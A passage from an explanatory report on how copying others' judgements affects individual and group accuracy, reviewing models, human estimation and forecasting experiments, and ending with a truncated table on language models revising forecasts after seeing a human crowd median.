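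Kong and colleagues then compared networks with the same average number of neighbours. Networks in which everyone had the same number reached the highest peak accuracy but locked in at the lowest social weight. Networks with a very unequal distribution, and so many poorly connected members, had a lower peak, but their accuracy fell at a higher social weight and more gradually. A network without loops, in which information flows only one way, never locked in, because an old answer can't return to the people it came from. It also had the lowest peak, since its members averaged out less noise.

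A member can also ignore all their neighbours for a while. The paper cites field studies in which foraging birds stopped copying others when copying worked poorly. In the model, each member is in either a copying mode or an independent mode. At each step, a member has a probability of 0.0002 of finding out whether their latest choice was right, and switches modes if it was wrong. This check happens about once every 5,000 steps, or once in twenty flips of the truth.

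The researchers tested this with an $\omega$ of 4, where a group that sees only choices normally locks in. All members began by copying, and at first the group didn't react. As members discovered errors and stopped copying, the group began to follow the truth, after about 4,250 steps in the run the paper shows. The number of copiers then levelled off, because independent members also make mistakes and go back to copying. For example, if copiers are wrong 5 per cent of the time and independent members 33 per cent, equal numbers switch each way when about 13 per cent of the group is independent.

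The copiers gain most from this arrangement. Once the group is tracking the truth, their choices contain more information about it than those of the independent members, who have only their own noisy observations. Peak accuracy is slightly lower than without the switching rule, but the sudden collapse disappears, so the group does well over a wide range of social weights. The remedy works only if members sometimes learn the right answer.

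### Why selection favours too much copying

In simulations, Torney, Lorenzi and colleagues (2015), in *Social information use and the evolution of unresponsiveness in collective systems*, found that natural selection pushes animals towards the steep drop beyond the best weight rather than keeping them well away from it. The simulated animals choose between two answers, and at each step each one sees the choices of a few others picked at random. It combines these with a private estimate by Bayes' rule, treating each neighbour's choice as independent evidence.

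In this model, social weight is measured by how likely a member assumes a neighbour is to be right. This probability runs from 0.5 (ignoring neighbours) to 1 (always following them). With four neighbours and the noise in one of the simulations, assumed probabilities of 0.55, 0.6 and 0.7 are equivalent to total social weights of 0.67, 0.80 and 0.89.

In the first generation nobody copies. Members leave offspring in proportion to their accuracy, and the offspring inherit their parent's assumed probability with a small random change. Accuracy rises at first as copying spreads. But copying keeps increasing past the level at which the group is most accurate and settles close to the point where the group stops responding. Groups near this point react late to a change and then switch almost all at once.

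Torney and colleagues explain this by dividing the time after each change into a delay, when most members are wrong, and the rest, when most are right. Suppose that copying slightly more raises a member's chance of being right by 1 percentage point while the majority is right, and lowers it by 3 points while the majority is wrong. Copying more then raises that member's average accuracy as long as delays take up less than a quarter of the time. But if everybody copies more, the delays also get longer. If they grow by 1 per cent of the total time, and members are 60 points less accurate during a delay, this lowers everyone's average accuracy by 0.6 points. The group's accuracy is therefore highest when delays take up a tenth of the time, but members keep copying more until delays take up a quarter.

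This is another example of free-riding. The outcome can also be unstable, because accuracy drops steeply near the point where copying settles. In one set of simulations, making mutations ten times larger caused the population to swing between accurate generations and generations that did not respond at all. After each collapse, selection favoured members who copied less, accuracy recovered, and copying began to increase again.

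Members who share numerical estimates have the same conflict of interest, but they lose less accuracy because of it. Frongillo, Schoenebeck and Tamuz (2011), in *Social Learning in a Changing World*, study a truth that moves by a random amount at each step, and prove that members who each minimise their own error can all end up less accurate than they would be under a suitable fixed rule. In a very large group where everyone sees everyone, if a private signal has ten times the variance of one step of the truth, these members give their own signal a weight of 0.21, and their error variance is 2.10 times the variance of one step. If they all gave it a weight of 0.29, their error variance would be 1.86 times the variance of one step. When a private signal has the same variance as one step, their error variance is about 1 per cent higher than it could be.

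In *Social Learning in a Dynamic Environment*, Dasaratha, Golub and Hak (2018) found a similar gap in a ring of 100 people who each see two others. With noisy signals, people gave their own signal a weight of 0.192, while 0.234 would have been best for everyone. With better signals, they gave it a weight of 0.570, while 0.586 would have been best.

They also show that members can sometimes separate new information from old. Suppose the truth has moved from 50 to 100, and a member has many neighbours. Half of them put a weight of 0.6 on their new signals and 0.4 on the old value, while the other half put 0.3 on their new signals and 0.7 on the old value. The two halves then average 80 and 65. A member who knows the weights can work out that the old value was 50 and the new one is 100, because no other pair of values gives both averages. If all the neighbours put 0.6 on their new signals, they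 would average 80, and the member couldn't separate the old value from the new one, however many neighbours there were.

As a result, worse signals for a few people can help the rest. Dasaratha and colleagues calculated what would happen in the social networks of 43 Indian villages if the 8 per cent of people without electricity had much noisier signals than everyone else. The median person's estimate became more accurate in the vast majority of villages. But this requires people to know how their neighbours form estimates, and to remove old information by giving some of those estimates negative weight. People who take every estimate at face value can't do this.

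### Herding in experiments

People also get stuck on old answers. Toyokawa, Whalen and Laland (2019), in *Social learning strategies regulate the wisdom and madness of interactive crowds*, analysed the choices of 699 people online, 126 of whom played alone and the rest in groups of various sizes. Each person chose 70 times among three slot machines with noisy payouts. One machine was the best until round 41, when one of the other two became the best. Players in groups could see how many of the others had chosen each machine in the previous round.

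The researchers varied how difficult the machines were to tell apart. When the differences were large, larger groups did better after the change than smaller groups. When the differences were moderate, groups did better than lone players for most of the first 40 rounds but worse than lone players just after the change, and larger groups were more likely to stay with the old machine. When the differences were small, group size had little effect.

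To explain this, Toyokawa and colleagues fitted a model to each player's choices. The model's social weight, which is on the same scale as in this report, averaged about 0.3. It was higher in larger groups and generally fell as the game went on. A second parameter, the conformity exponent, measures how strongly copiers favour the popular option. If six of ten others chose one machine and four another, a copier picks the first with probability 0.60 when the exponent is 1, about 0.66 when it is 1.65 and about 0.77 when it is 3. The average exponent was 1.65 in the easy version of the task, 3.0 in the moderate version and 2.7 in the hard version.

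The researchers then used the fitted values to simulate groups 10,000 times for each version. After the change, large groups beat small ones in 59.5 per cent of runs in the easy version, while small groups beat large ones in 69.5 per cent in the moderate version. The hard version was almost even, probably because some players chose at random or avoided the popular machine, which kept the group exploring. In other simulations with a high social weight and a high exponent, whole groups settled on a good or a bad machine almost at random and stayed there. The real groups did not get stuck this way, which the researchers attribute to their low social weight.

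The simulations use values fitted to the same players, so their agreement with the experiment is not an independent test. Group size was also not fully random, because people who arrived late tended to end up in smaller groups.

In *Conformity and Group Performance*, Abofol, Erev and Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2023) varied conformity directly. They randomly assigned students to groups of three, which chose between two buttons by majority vote for 100 rounds. The better button became the worse one after round 60. In half of the groups, players lost two points for being in the minority and gained one for being in the majority. These groups did slightly better before the change, but the difference was not statistically significant. Afterwards they adapted most slowly, and 40 rounds later they were still choosing the better button only about half the time. Players in the other groups gave the majority's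 view less weight after the change, while players with the conformity bonus kept following it.

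## How people weight others' judgements in experiments

The models either assume a social weight or calculate the best one. Experimenters can measure the weight people actually use by asking them for an estimate, showing them others' estimates, and asking again. Someone who says 100, sees 200 and then says 130 has used a social weight of 0.3.

### Groups that agree without getting closer to the truth

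In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich, in groups of twelve, six questions about Swiss geography, population and crime. Students sat in separate cubicles and answered each question five times. Between rounds, they saw none of the others' estimates on two questions, the average of the group's last estimates on two, and everyone's estimates so far on the other two. They earned money only for accuracy, receiving 1.40 Swiss francs for an estimate within 10 per cent of the truth and less for one within 20 or 40 per cent.

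Most first guesses were too low and a few were enormous. Switzerland had 184 inhabitants per square kilometre, but the mean guess was 2,644 and the median 130. The researchers therefore analysed the logarithms of the estimates, so that guessing half the true value counts as the same size of error as guessing twice the true value. The group's answer on this scale is the geometric mean, which was 132 for the population density question.

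When students saw one another's estimates, diversity fell sharply but the group's error fell only slightly. The error fell most when students saw the group's average, and Lorenz and colleagues trace the decline to a quirk of the design. The average shown was the arithmetic mean, which was above the truth on all six questions, while the geometric mean was below it on all six. Students who moved towards the number they saw therefore pulled the group's answer up towards the truth.

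Convergence can also leave the true value at the edge of the group's estimates or outside them. If the three members who said 80, 110 and 140 move halfway to their mean twice, they end at 102.5, 110 and 117.5. The true value of 100 is now outside the range, so an outsider who consulted all three would wrongly conclude that it lay between their estimates. Lorenz and colleagues scored each group from 6, when the truth lay between the two middle estimates, to 0, when it lay outside all twelve. Groups that saw others' estimates scored about one point lower than groups that didn't, and their members became more confident.

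### The dispute over how to measure accuracy

Farrell (2011) pointed out in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd* that the students' own estimates improved in the same data. Rauhut (2011) accepted this in *Reply to Farrell*, written for the Zurich team, since the diversity prediction theorem implies that individual estimates improve when diversity falls and the group's error stays the same. But Rauhut objected that an outside decision-maker who sees a confident group and a narrow range of answers may still look for the truth in the wrong place, which Rauhut calls "collective tunnel vision".

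The two sides also disagreed about the rise in confidence. Farrell linked it to the students' higher rewards, and Rauhut answered that students learned their rewards only after rating their confidence. But people can expect an estimate based on twelve guesses to beat one based only on their own without seeing a reward. The students' greater confidence in their own estimates was at least partly justified, though it would mislead anyone who took it as a sign that the group had improved.

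Jayles, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *How social information can improve estimation accuracy in human groups*, criticise earlier studies for treating a loss of diversity as harmful in itself, even though it lowers average individual error by the same amount. They use two measures on a logarithmic scale, the distance of the median estimate from the truth and the median distance of individual estimates from the truth. They call the second "collective accuracy", but this report calls it individual accuracy.

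Other experiments confirm that individuals become more accurate after seeing others' judgements. In *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, people in groups of six judged proportions three times. Their median error, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 11.9 to 10.0 and then to 9.8, so nearly all the improvement came from the first exchange.

Groups can do worse when people see others' answers before forming their own. Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues (2019), in *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*, collected more than 500,000 answers to 1,000 questions from nearly 2,000 people, none of whom answered the same question twice. Some first saw the crowd's answer so far, which was the median for numerical questions and the most popular choices for the others. This made the crowd's final answer less accurate than when people saw nothing. Seeing the three latest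 answers, or three of the most confident ones, made little difference. A running consensus exposes everyone to much the same early mistakes, whereas the three latest answers vary from person to person.

### Who copies and who doesn't

Jayles and colleagues measured how social weights vary from person to person. In their French experiment, people gave 5,394 pairs of estimates on 29 hard questions, some about astronomical quantities. Each participant made an estimate, saw the geometric mean of the last one or three answers from earlier participants, and estimated again. The researchers calculated the social weight on a logarithmic scale, so someone who says 100, sees 10,000 and answers 1,000 has a weight of 0.5. Weights could also be below 0, for people who move away from what they see, or above 1, for people who overshoot it.

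The median weight was 0.34. Many people used a weight of exactly 0 and kept their own estimate, while fewer used exactly 1 and adopted the estimate they saw. Most of the rest settled on a number between the two estimates. A similar experiment in Japan produced nearly the same distribution.

People were fairly consistent in how much they copied others. Jayles and colleagues found that, on the last five questions, the quarter of participants who had copied least on the first 24 kept their own estimate about seven times as often as they adopted the other one. The quarter who had copied most kept their own less than twice as often as they adopted the other.

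Confident people copied less, and their answers were more accurate, especially those they gave before seeing anyone else's. This is probably because people who know something about a question are both surer and closer to the truth, so they should also give others' estimates less weight under inverse-variance weighting. The people who kept their estimates had the best first answers, and those who adopted the estimate they were shown or moved past it had the worst. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* proposes using this pattern to improve a group's answer by taking account of how strongly each person resists influence.

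Participants also gave more weight to numbers that were further from their own, up to a factor of about 300. An earlier study found the opposite on questions about which people know a lot. Both responses can be reasonable, because a distant answer suggests that the other person is wrong if you know the subject well, but that your own guess may be off if you don't.

### Planting true and false answers

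Jayles and colleagues had also inserted the correct answer into the sequence of earlier answers without telling the participants, so that it made up 0, 20, 43 or 80 per cent of the sequence. At 0 per cent, the group's median didn't improve significantly. The median moved closer to the truth as the share rose, and at 80 per cent the people who adopted what they saw became almost perfectly accurate. People who kept their own estimates began as the most accurate and gained nothing. Real groups rarely have such good information, so the result shows that confident people can miss out by ignoring a reliable source, but not that they usually miss out by ignoring their neighbours.

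Jayles, Escobedo and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of incorrect social information on collective wisdom in human groups*, instead planted false answers, ranging from far too low to far too high, while 180 people estimated 32 quantities. Overestimates improved the results more than the truth would have, because people tend to underestimate large quantities and most move only part of the way towards the answers they are shown.

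Suppose the truth is 1,000, someone's first estimate is 300, and their social weight is 0.34 on the logarithmic scale.

| Number they see | New estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 206 | 4.9 times too low |
| 1,000 (the truth) | 452 | 2.2 times too low |
| 10,000 | 988 | 1 per cent too low |
| 100,000 | 2,162 | 2.2 times too high |

In the experiment, people who compromised became more accurate across the whole range of planted answers, except for the lowest ones when these made up 43 per cent of the sequence. Their first estimate was 3.3 times too low, so even a number a hundred times too high improves it, while a number ten times too low makes it worse.

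In simulations fitted to the data, planted answers that were only moderately too low made the group's median worse. Answers that were too high did so only when they were thousands of times too high, and the threshold was higher still when fewer were planted. That threshold is far beyond anything the experiment tested. The model also leaves out that people tended to give less weight to numbers more than a thousand times higher than their own than to numbers equally far below it, so it probably overstates how much exaggeration a group can absorb. False information helps only when the group errs in a known direction. If people overestimated, the same numbers would make their estimates worse.

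### Why people give others too little weight

Two people picked at random from the same group are equally likely to be the better judge, so each should give the other's judgement a weight of one half. In *Social information use and social information waste*, Morin, Jacquet and colleagues (2021) reviewed experiments of five types and found 45 studies in which people gave others too little weight and four in which they gave too much. In all 40 advice-taking experiments, the average weight given to advice was below one half in at least one condition. Psychologists call this underweighting egocentric discounting.

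Giving too little weight to one other person's estimate loses little accuracy. If two people have independent errors with a variance of 100, giving the other's estimate a weight of one half lowers the variance to 50, and a weight of 0.34 lowers it to 55. The loss is much larger with a bigger group. Someone who sees the average estimate of eleven equally accurate strangers should give it a weight of eleven twelfths, which lowers the variance to 8.3. A weight of 0.34 lowers it only to 45.

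One common explanation for egocentric discounting is that people know the reasons for their own opinion but not for anyone else's. However, people also give too much weight to a stranger's estimate when the experimenter tells them it is their own, even though they can't know the reasons behind it. The same finding counts against anchoring, the tendency to stay near whatever number came first. Egocentric discounting also persists when people make a series of unrelated estimates between their first answer and the revision, which should have weakened any anchor.

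People may attend more to information they have worked for, which could explain part of why they overweight their own information. But they also overweight it when they passively receive both their own information and other people's judgements. In one such task, as in the cascade model, participants take turns guessing which of two urns a ball came from after seeing their own ball and everyone's earlier guesses. They lose a substantial part of their possible earnings by relying too much on their own ball.

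Experimenters have also found the habit in Japan, in China and among herders in the Andes, so it isn't peculiar to individualistic Western societies, though its strength varies. A general reluctance to change one's mind doesn't explain it, because in several of these tasks people made nearly the best possible use of feedback on their own choices but poor use of information about other people's choices.

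Some explanations treat discounting others' judgements as useful. It might protect people from manipulation, but then they should be most wary of deliberate messages, and in one experiment people followed their predecessors' advice more readily than they copied their actions. It might also be a response to Rogers' paradox, in which copying stops being beneficial once too many others copy. That would explain why people differ so much, but it would make sense only if most people relied on others too much, and in the experiments most rely on them too little.

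Self-confidence predicts who discounts others' judgements most, and someone who really is better informed than others should listen to them less. But this doesn't explain why people of average knowledge would think they are better informed. Morin and colleagues conclude that no single explanation fits all the evidence.

People don't always underweight others' judgements. In the gambling experiments in *Reward and Imitation in Social Conformity*, participants were more likely to stay with an option that had just lost if both other players had chosen it than if both had chosen the alternative.

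### Calibration and herding

A group's answer depends on whose estimates people move towards, as well as how far they move. Pilgrim and Becker distinguish two patterns of influence. Calibration, $C$, is high when people with smaller errors have more influence. It is the correlation between members' influence and their squared errors, with the sign reversed. Herding, $H$, is high when people whose estimates are closer to the group mean have more influence. It is the correlation between influence and squared distance from that mean, also with the sign reversed.

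Write $\beta$ for the group's final error divided by its initial error, before squaring. If $\beta$ is 0.5, the group's mean is half as far from the truth as it was. With $c$ for the initial mean, $\theta$ for the truth and $c_v$ for centralisation, Pilgrim and Becker show that

$$\beta=1+\frac{c_v}{2(c-\theta)^2}\left(s_{d}\,H-s_{e}\,C\right)$$

Here $s_d$ and $s_e$ are the standard deviations of the squared distances from the mean and of the squared errors. The formula holds after any number of rounds if members update as in the DeGroot model. Herding raises the group's error and calibration lowers it, but neither has any effect if everyone has equal influence.

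Suppose the truth is 100, one member of a group of four estimates 100, and the other three estimate 140. The mean is 130, with a squared error of 900, and the members' average squared error is 1,200. If they then talk until they agree, the group and its members end with the same error.

| Influence of the member who is right | Agreed estimate | Squared error | Group (900 before) | Members on average (1,200 before) |
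|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 136 | 1,296 | worse | worse |
| 20% | 132 | 1,024 | worse | better |
| 25% | 130 | 900 | same | better |
| 50% | 120 | 400 | better | better |

In the first two rows, influence goes to the three members who are close to the average and wrong, so $H$ is 1 and $C$ is −1. The members still become more accurate on average if the one who is right keeps at least 14 per cent of the influence. This is because their average error was initially larger than the error of the group's mean, so the mean can get somewhat worse before it is as inaccurate as they were. The member who was right becomes less accurate in every row.

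The effects of calibration and herding can also cancel out. Suppose three members estimate 80, 110 and 140, and the one who says 110 is both the most accurate and the closest to the group's mean. If that member has half the influence and the other two share the rest equally, the weighted mean is still 110.

Too much calibration can make a group's mean less accurate. If everyone in that group adopts the answer of 80, influence has gone to someone more accurate than the average member, and $C$ is positive, at 0.33. But the group's mean moves from 10 too high to 20 too low, and its squared error rises from 100 to 400. The members' average squared error again falls, from 700 to 400.

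In the six experiments that Pilgrim and Becker reanalysed, people who revised their estimates were more likely to improve than to get worse, even in many groups whose mean got worse. The exception was star networks whose mean got worse, where the chance of improving was about even. Even the most accurate quarter of people were more likely to improve than not. The researchers ranked people by their accuracy on other questions, because someone whose first guess happens to be very good will usually do worse next time.

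Pilgrim and Becker couldn't measure calibration and herding because they couldn't tell from the experiments how much influence each person had. Their formula explains how individuals can gain while the group loses, but nobody has shown how much calibration and herding each contribute in real groups. Becker's earlier finding that accurate people revise less is indirect evidence of calibration.

### Paying people for their own accuracy

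People rewarded for their own accuracy have good reason to copy others, whatever the effect on the group. Bazazi, von Zimmermann and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity*, with 141 people in 23 groups. Participants answered 16 questions about places in London by moving a dot on a map, then answered each one again. On half of the questions, they saw a star at the mean of the group's first answers before they revised. Accuracy earned entries in a prize draw, judged by each person's own answer in some trials and by the group's mean in others.

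When people were rewarded individually, seeing the star made their answers more alike and the group's mean less accurate. Each effect had an estimated probability above 99 per cent of being real. When people were rewarded as a group, the evidence for either effect was weak, with probabilities of 73 and 69 per cent.

The star did little harm under group rewards. But when the researchers compared the two reward schemes directly, they found no strong evidence of an overall difference in diversity or group error. The claim in the paper's abstract that group rewards increased diversity and accuracy therefore goes further than the results.

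It is also unclear why the group's mean got worse. If everyone had moved the same fraction of the way towards the star, the mean would not have changed. People whose answers had been pulling the mean towards the truth may have moved further than the rest, or people may have changed their answers for other reasons. Group averages can't show which happened.

Other evidence, however, suggests that rewards can make people conform less. *The power of social influence* replicated Solomon Asch's conformity experiment with 210 participants, who judged the lengths of lines after others had deliberately given wrong answers. They followed the wrong answer 33 per cent of the time without a reward for being right and 25 per cent of the time with one. The paper also cites a study in which individual rewards made people conform less when they predicted stock prices.

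Rewards for accuracy may push people towards whichever source they think is better. In Asch's task people can see the right answer, so a reward would make them rely more on their own judgement. Few people know exactly where a place is on a map of London, so the same reward would make them rely more on the group's average. This would also fit Morin and colleagues' observation that rewards for accuracy usually reduce egocentric discounting without eliminating it.

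### What short laboratory tasks leave out

In almost all these experiments, people's competence is fixed before they start. Lorenz and colleagues forbade their students to use phones or the internet. Simoiu and colleagues timed each question, partly to discourage people from looking up answers. Jayles and colleagues chose questions about which people knew very little. Researchers need such controls to measure social weight cleanly, but the controls also prevent people from choosing whether to learn.

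In the models, copying does the most harm when it replaces learning. In the earlier ten-person example, the group lost accuracy because eight members copied instead of learning. An experimenter who recruits people whose knowledge is already fixed can't observe this loss, so copying may look less harmful than it is. A direct test would let people spend time or money on learning before they answer, and tell only some of them that they will see the others' estimates.

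The closest evidence comes from tasks in which people gather information as they go. In one task that Morin and colleagues review, participants designed virtual arrowheads and earned rewards for simulated hunts. When they had to choose between getting feedback on their own design and seeing other people's designs, they tended to choose the feedback, even though copying would have earned them more. This suggests that people may free-ride less than the models predict. But feedback on an arrowhead takes one turn to get, whereas real expertise can take years, and people who prefer their own information when it takes little effort may still copy when learning is hard.

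## Adjusting weights with feedback, and the case of forecasting groups

Every formula for the best social weight depends on the size of people's errors, which a new group doesn't know. If members learn the right answer after each question, they can estimate this from their records. In the earlier example, the member's errors have a variance of 100 and the neighbour's have a variance of 400. If the member sets the weight by treating each person's average squared error so far as the true variance, and the errors are normally distributed, the combined estimate has an expected variance of about 104 after three questions, 86 after ten and 82 after thirty. The ideal weight would give 80, and ignoring the neighbour gives 100. A record of three questions is therefore too short to act on, but ten questions bring most of the benefit.

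### Groups that choose whom to follow

In *Adaptive social networks promote the wisdom of crowds*, Almaatouq, Noriega-Campero and colleagues (2020) tested whether people can use such records. Online participants in groups of 12 estimated the correlation in 20 scatter plots, one per round. All 12 plots in a round had the same true correlation, but some were harder to read because they had fewer points or misleading outliers. Each person's plot quality stayed the same for ten rounds, and then the researchers reshuffled who got the harder plots. Participants didn't know the quality of their own plots or anyone else's.

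In every round, people first guessed alone, then saw their neighbours' answers and could revise. The first experiment, with 719 people, compared fixed networks, in which everyone saw three randomly chosen others, with networks in which people could choose up to three others to follow after each round. Everyone in both kinds of network saw the whole group's scores. In the second experiment, with 702 people, members of all connected groups could choose whom to follow, and saw either no scores, only their own, or everyone's.

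The table gives the reduction in absolute error. Rounds 6–10 and 16–20 are those in which groups had had time to adapt.

| Comparison | Individual error, all rounds | Error of the group's mean, all rounds | Individual error, rounds 6–10 and 16–20 | Error of the group's mean, rounds 6–10 and 16–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice of neighbours, against fixed neighbours | 17% | 18% | 36% | 40% |
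| Own score visible, against no scores | 7% (not significant) | 11% (not significant) | 21% | 29% |
| Everyone's scores visible, against own score only | 20% | 16% | 32% | 29% |

Free choice helped about twice as much in the adapted rounds as over the whole game, so it can't have helped much just after the start or just after the reshuffle.

Even the best member of a group could gain from the others. In Almaatouq and colleagues' first experiment, the error of the person with the best first guesses in each group fell by about 7 per cent after they saw others' answers. In the second, it fell by 12 per cent when everyone's scores were visible. The best members didn't improve when they saw no scores or only their own. In the adapted rounds, the mean of a group that chose its own links had a 16 per cent lower error than the best of 12 people working alone.

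Two mechanisms explain this. People moved their links towards good performers. The correlation between a person's score and number of followers was 0.62 when everyone's scores were visible, 0.3 when people saw only their own, and 0.2 when they saw no scores. The networks became more centralised over the rounds, decentralised slightly after the reshuffle, and then centralised again around the people who now had the good plots.

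But if people had only copied the best performer, the group could never have beaten that person. People whose first guess was accurate also moved less towards their neighbours, a second mechanism that Pilgrim and Becker call calibration. The person with the best record isn't the best on every plot, so even that person gains by giving way on plots where someone else is surer. Calibration works without scores, but less well, because someone who feels sure of an answer can also conclude that a neighbour who disagrees is unreliable. Scores strengthened the link between accuracy and resistance to neighbours' guesses over the rounds.

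A group could also use the records to average only its best members' estimates. When the researchers did this, dropping the weakest members reduced error until about four of the 12 were left. With fewer than that, the estimates became more variable and eventually less accurate.

Records of past accuracy are useful only if they predict future accuracy. They hardly did in Becker and colleagues' star networks, but they did by design in this experiment, because the quality of each person's plots stayed the same for ten rounds. How quickly to act on a record depends on how long it stays valid. In simulations by Almaatouq and colleagues, networks that rewired quickly did better when conditions changed often, while slower ones ended up more accurate when changes were rare.

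### Learning when to copy

Members can also learn a rule for copying without keeping a record of anyone. Barfuss, Tittel and Mann (2026), in *Learning Together, Better, Faster*, simulate two agents that learn only from rewards. The world is in state A or B, and an agent gains 1 for naming the right state and loses 1 for naming the wrong one. Each agent gets a private signal that points to A or B and is either strong or weak. One agent, chosen by coin toss, answers first, and the other sees that answer before giving its own. At the start the agents don't know what the signals or the other's answer mean, but they become more likely to repeat whatever has earned high rewards in the same situation.

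When the two states are equally common and the signals reasonably noisy, the agent who answers second learns to copy whenever its own signal is weak and to trust a strong one. This raised the average reward by up to 14 per cent compared with learning alone. At about the noise level where the gain peaks, the signal is

- strong and right 36 per cent of the time,
- weak and right 28 per cent,
- weak and wrong 22 per cent,
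- strong and wrong 14 per cent.

An agent alone is therefore right 64 per cent of the time. An agent who answers second and copies on weak signals is right with probability 0.36 + 0.50 × 0.64 = 0.68. The average of the two is 66 per cent, so copying adds two percentage points of accuracy. The reward rises by 14 per cent because it is the difference between the chances of being right and wrong, which is only 0.28 for a lone agent and averages 0.32 for the pair.

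Agents gain less when one state is much more common than the other, because they can usually guess the state without help. When the rarer state occurred one time in ten or less, the largest gain fell below 10 per cent. The agents also learned more complicated rules. Under some conditions the second agent followed the first only when the first named the more common state. The gain disappeared once the signals were so noisy that the first agent always named the more common state, since its answer then gave the second agent no information.

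Barfuss and colleagues also found that agents with an internal model of their environment, who can work out the expected reward of an action even in situations they rarely meet, learned about twice as fast in pairs as alone. Agents without a model, who learn only from experience, took about twice as long in pairs, because seeing another agent's answer multiplies the number of situations to learn about and each one comes up less often. But even they reached most of a lone agent's final reward in about the time the lone agent needed, and used the remaining time to learn to gain more by copying.

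The faster learning depends on the model's convention that a round in which two agents answer one after the other takes no longer than a single answer given alone. The model doubles the rewards in pairs to match. An agent that lost time waiting for its partner would lose some or all of the advantage.

### Changing who sees whom without feedback

A group that forecasts a single event has no earlier rounds to learn from. Burton, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmically mediating communication to enhance collective decision-making in online social networks*, asked whether software could improve such a group by changing the links between members while they talk. They tried three rules in groups of 16, none of which needs to know the truth:

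- **Mean-extreme.** If the group's average probability is below 50 per cent, the three people with the highest forecasts start to see the lowest one. If it is above 50 per cent, the three with the lowest forecasts see the highest one. This pulls outliers towards the average.
- **Polarize.** The people with the highest and lowest forecasts stop seeing anyone else's, and each becomes visible to two people in the middle. This preserves diversity.
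- **Scheduling.** People talk in pairs, and nobody meets the same partner twice.

In January 2021, 704 people used one of these rules or a fixed network to forecast ten events, such as whether Bitcoin would be worth less than $30,000 on 8 February. Each person gave a probability and a short reason, then revised four times after seeing their neighbours' answers. The researchers measured each group's accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the group's average probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

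Burton and colleagues' preregistered test found no significant difference between the four conditions. The groups with fixed networks averaged 0.27, worse than always forecasting 50 per cent would score, and only 228 of the 440 group forecasts were on the right side of 50 per cent. Changing who talks to whom can't improve forecasts much if hardly anyone has information to pass on.

In an unplanned analysis, the researchers compared each group before and after the discussion. Communication helped groups under the polarize rule more than groups with fixed networks, by 0.03 ($p=0.044$). The difference was not significant when they measured error by its absolute size or its square root, so it is weak evidence.

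The rules were then simulated on the 54 estimation tasks used to show how the skew of first estimates affects the value of a hub. On average, the four conditions were almost equally accurate. The mean-extreme rule did best on 31 tasks, mostly those where a few people had guessed very high. The polarize rule did best on 15 tasks with little skew, and scheduling did best on the eight in between. A group could choose a rule by looking at the shape of its first estimates, but so far only simulations support this. The mean-extreme and polarize rules also each made the group less accurate on the tasks that suited the other.

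### Forecasting alone, with the crowd in view, and in teams

Unlike Burton's participants, people in forecasting tournaments know something about the questions and get feedback over many months. In one tournament, sponsored by the US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, five university groups competed to produce the most accurate probabilities for geopolitical events. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, compared people who forecast alone, people who could see the crowd's forecast, and people who worked in teams. Team members were the most accurate and those who worked alone the least, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Uncertain Events on a Global Scale*. The researchers credit the teams' success to members who shared information, encouraged one another and discussed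 the issues.

After the first year, the researchers put the best 2 per cent of forecasters together in "elite teams", which were far more accurate than the other groups in the second year. Their members were better forecasters to begin with and also had better colleagues, so the difference combines both effects. Selecting them worked only because forecasting skill lasts. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), which covers 743 participants and 199 events over two years of the tournament, found that individual differences in skill were surprisingly consistent over time. A forecasting group can therefore set its weights from past scores, as the groups with the scatter plots did.

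The ranking of the three conditions concerns individual forecasters, so it doesn't show whether a group's average forecast is better when members can see one another's forecasts. Da and Huang, in *Harnessing the wisdom of crowds*, measured both individual and average accuracy on Estimize, a website where professional analysts, amateurs and students forecast companies' earnings per share. The more public information users viewed on the site before forecasting, the less weight they gave to their own information. Their individual forecasts became more accurate, but the average forecast became less accurate.

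People who look at others' forecasts do damage the average even if they use them perfectly. Suppose ten people forecast in turn, each with independent information that has an error variance of 100, and each sees the forecast before theirs. The best forecast for the tenth person gives the ninth person's forecast a weight of nine tenths and their own information a weight of one tenth. If everyone does the equivalent, the results are:

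| | Average variance of a member's forecast | Variance of the mean of all ten forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone forecasts alone | 100 | 10 |
| Everyone sees the previous forecast | 29.3 | 17.1 |

The tenth forecast contains everyone's information and has a variance of 10, so a group that could rely on such perfect weighting would do well to use only that forecast. But a consensus usually averages all the forecasts, which gives the first person's information 29 per cent of the weight and the tenth person's 1 per cent. This fits another finding by Da and Huang, described in Mendoza College of Business' *Following the crowd*, that herding did most harm when influential users forecast early.

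### Forecast first, share afterwards

Because people who choose to read others' forecasts may differ from people who don't, Da and Huang also ran experiments with the website, hiding others' forecasts for randomly selected stocks and users. Independent forecasts again gave a more accurate average. According to Olin Business School's *Olin research on the wisdom of crowds* (2019), the site's average was closer to the truth than the Wall Street consensus 64 per cent of the time when users couldn't see one another's estimates, and nearly 57 per cent when they could. From November 2015, Estimize asked its users to forecast blind.

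Hiding forecasts permanently would deprive individuals of the benefit of seeing them, but a group can keep both that benefit and an accurate average if it collects every forecast before showing any. In the example, all ten people would first write down a forecast based on their own information. The average of these forecasts has a variance of 10, and if members then see and adopt it, each member's forecast has the same variance, about a third of the average variance of 29.3 in the queue. The forecasting website Metaculus does something similar by showing its crowd forecast only some time after a question opens.

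The procedure protects the information people start with but doesn't add any. It leaves out collecting evidence and arguing about it, which made the tournament teams better. A group can do both after the first forecasts are in, and later use the stored forecasts to check whether its discussions helped.

### Language models that see the crowd's forecast

Researchers have run the same comparison with language models doing the copying. Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) report an early test in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*. They asked GPT-4 and Claude 2, two leading models of 2023, for probabilities on 31 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament, then told each model the median human forecast and let it revise its own.

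| Model | Brier score, first forecast | After seeing the human median | Plain average of first forecast and human median |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
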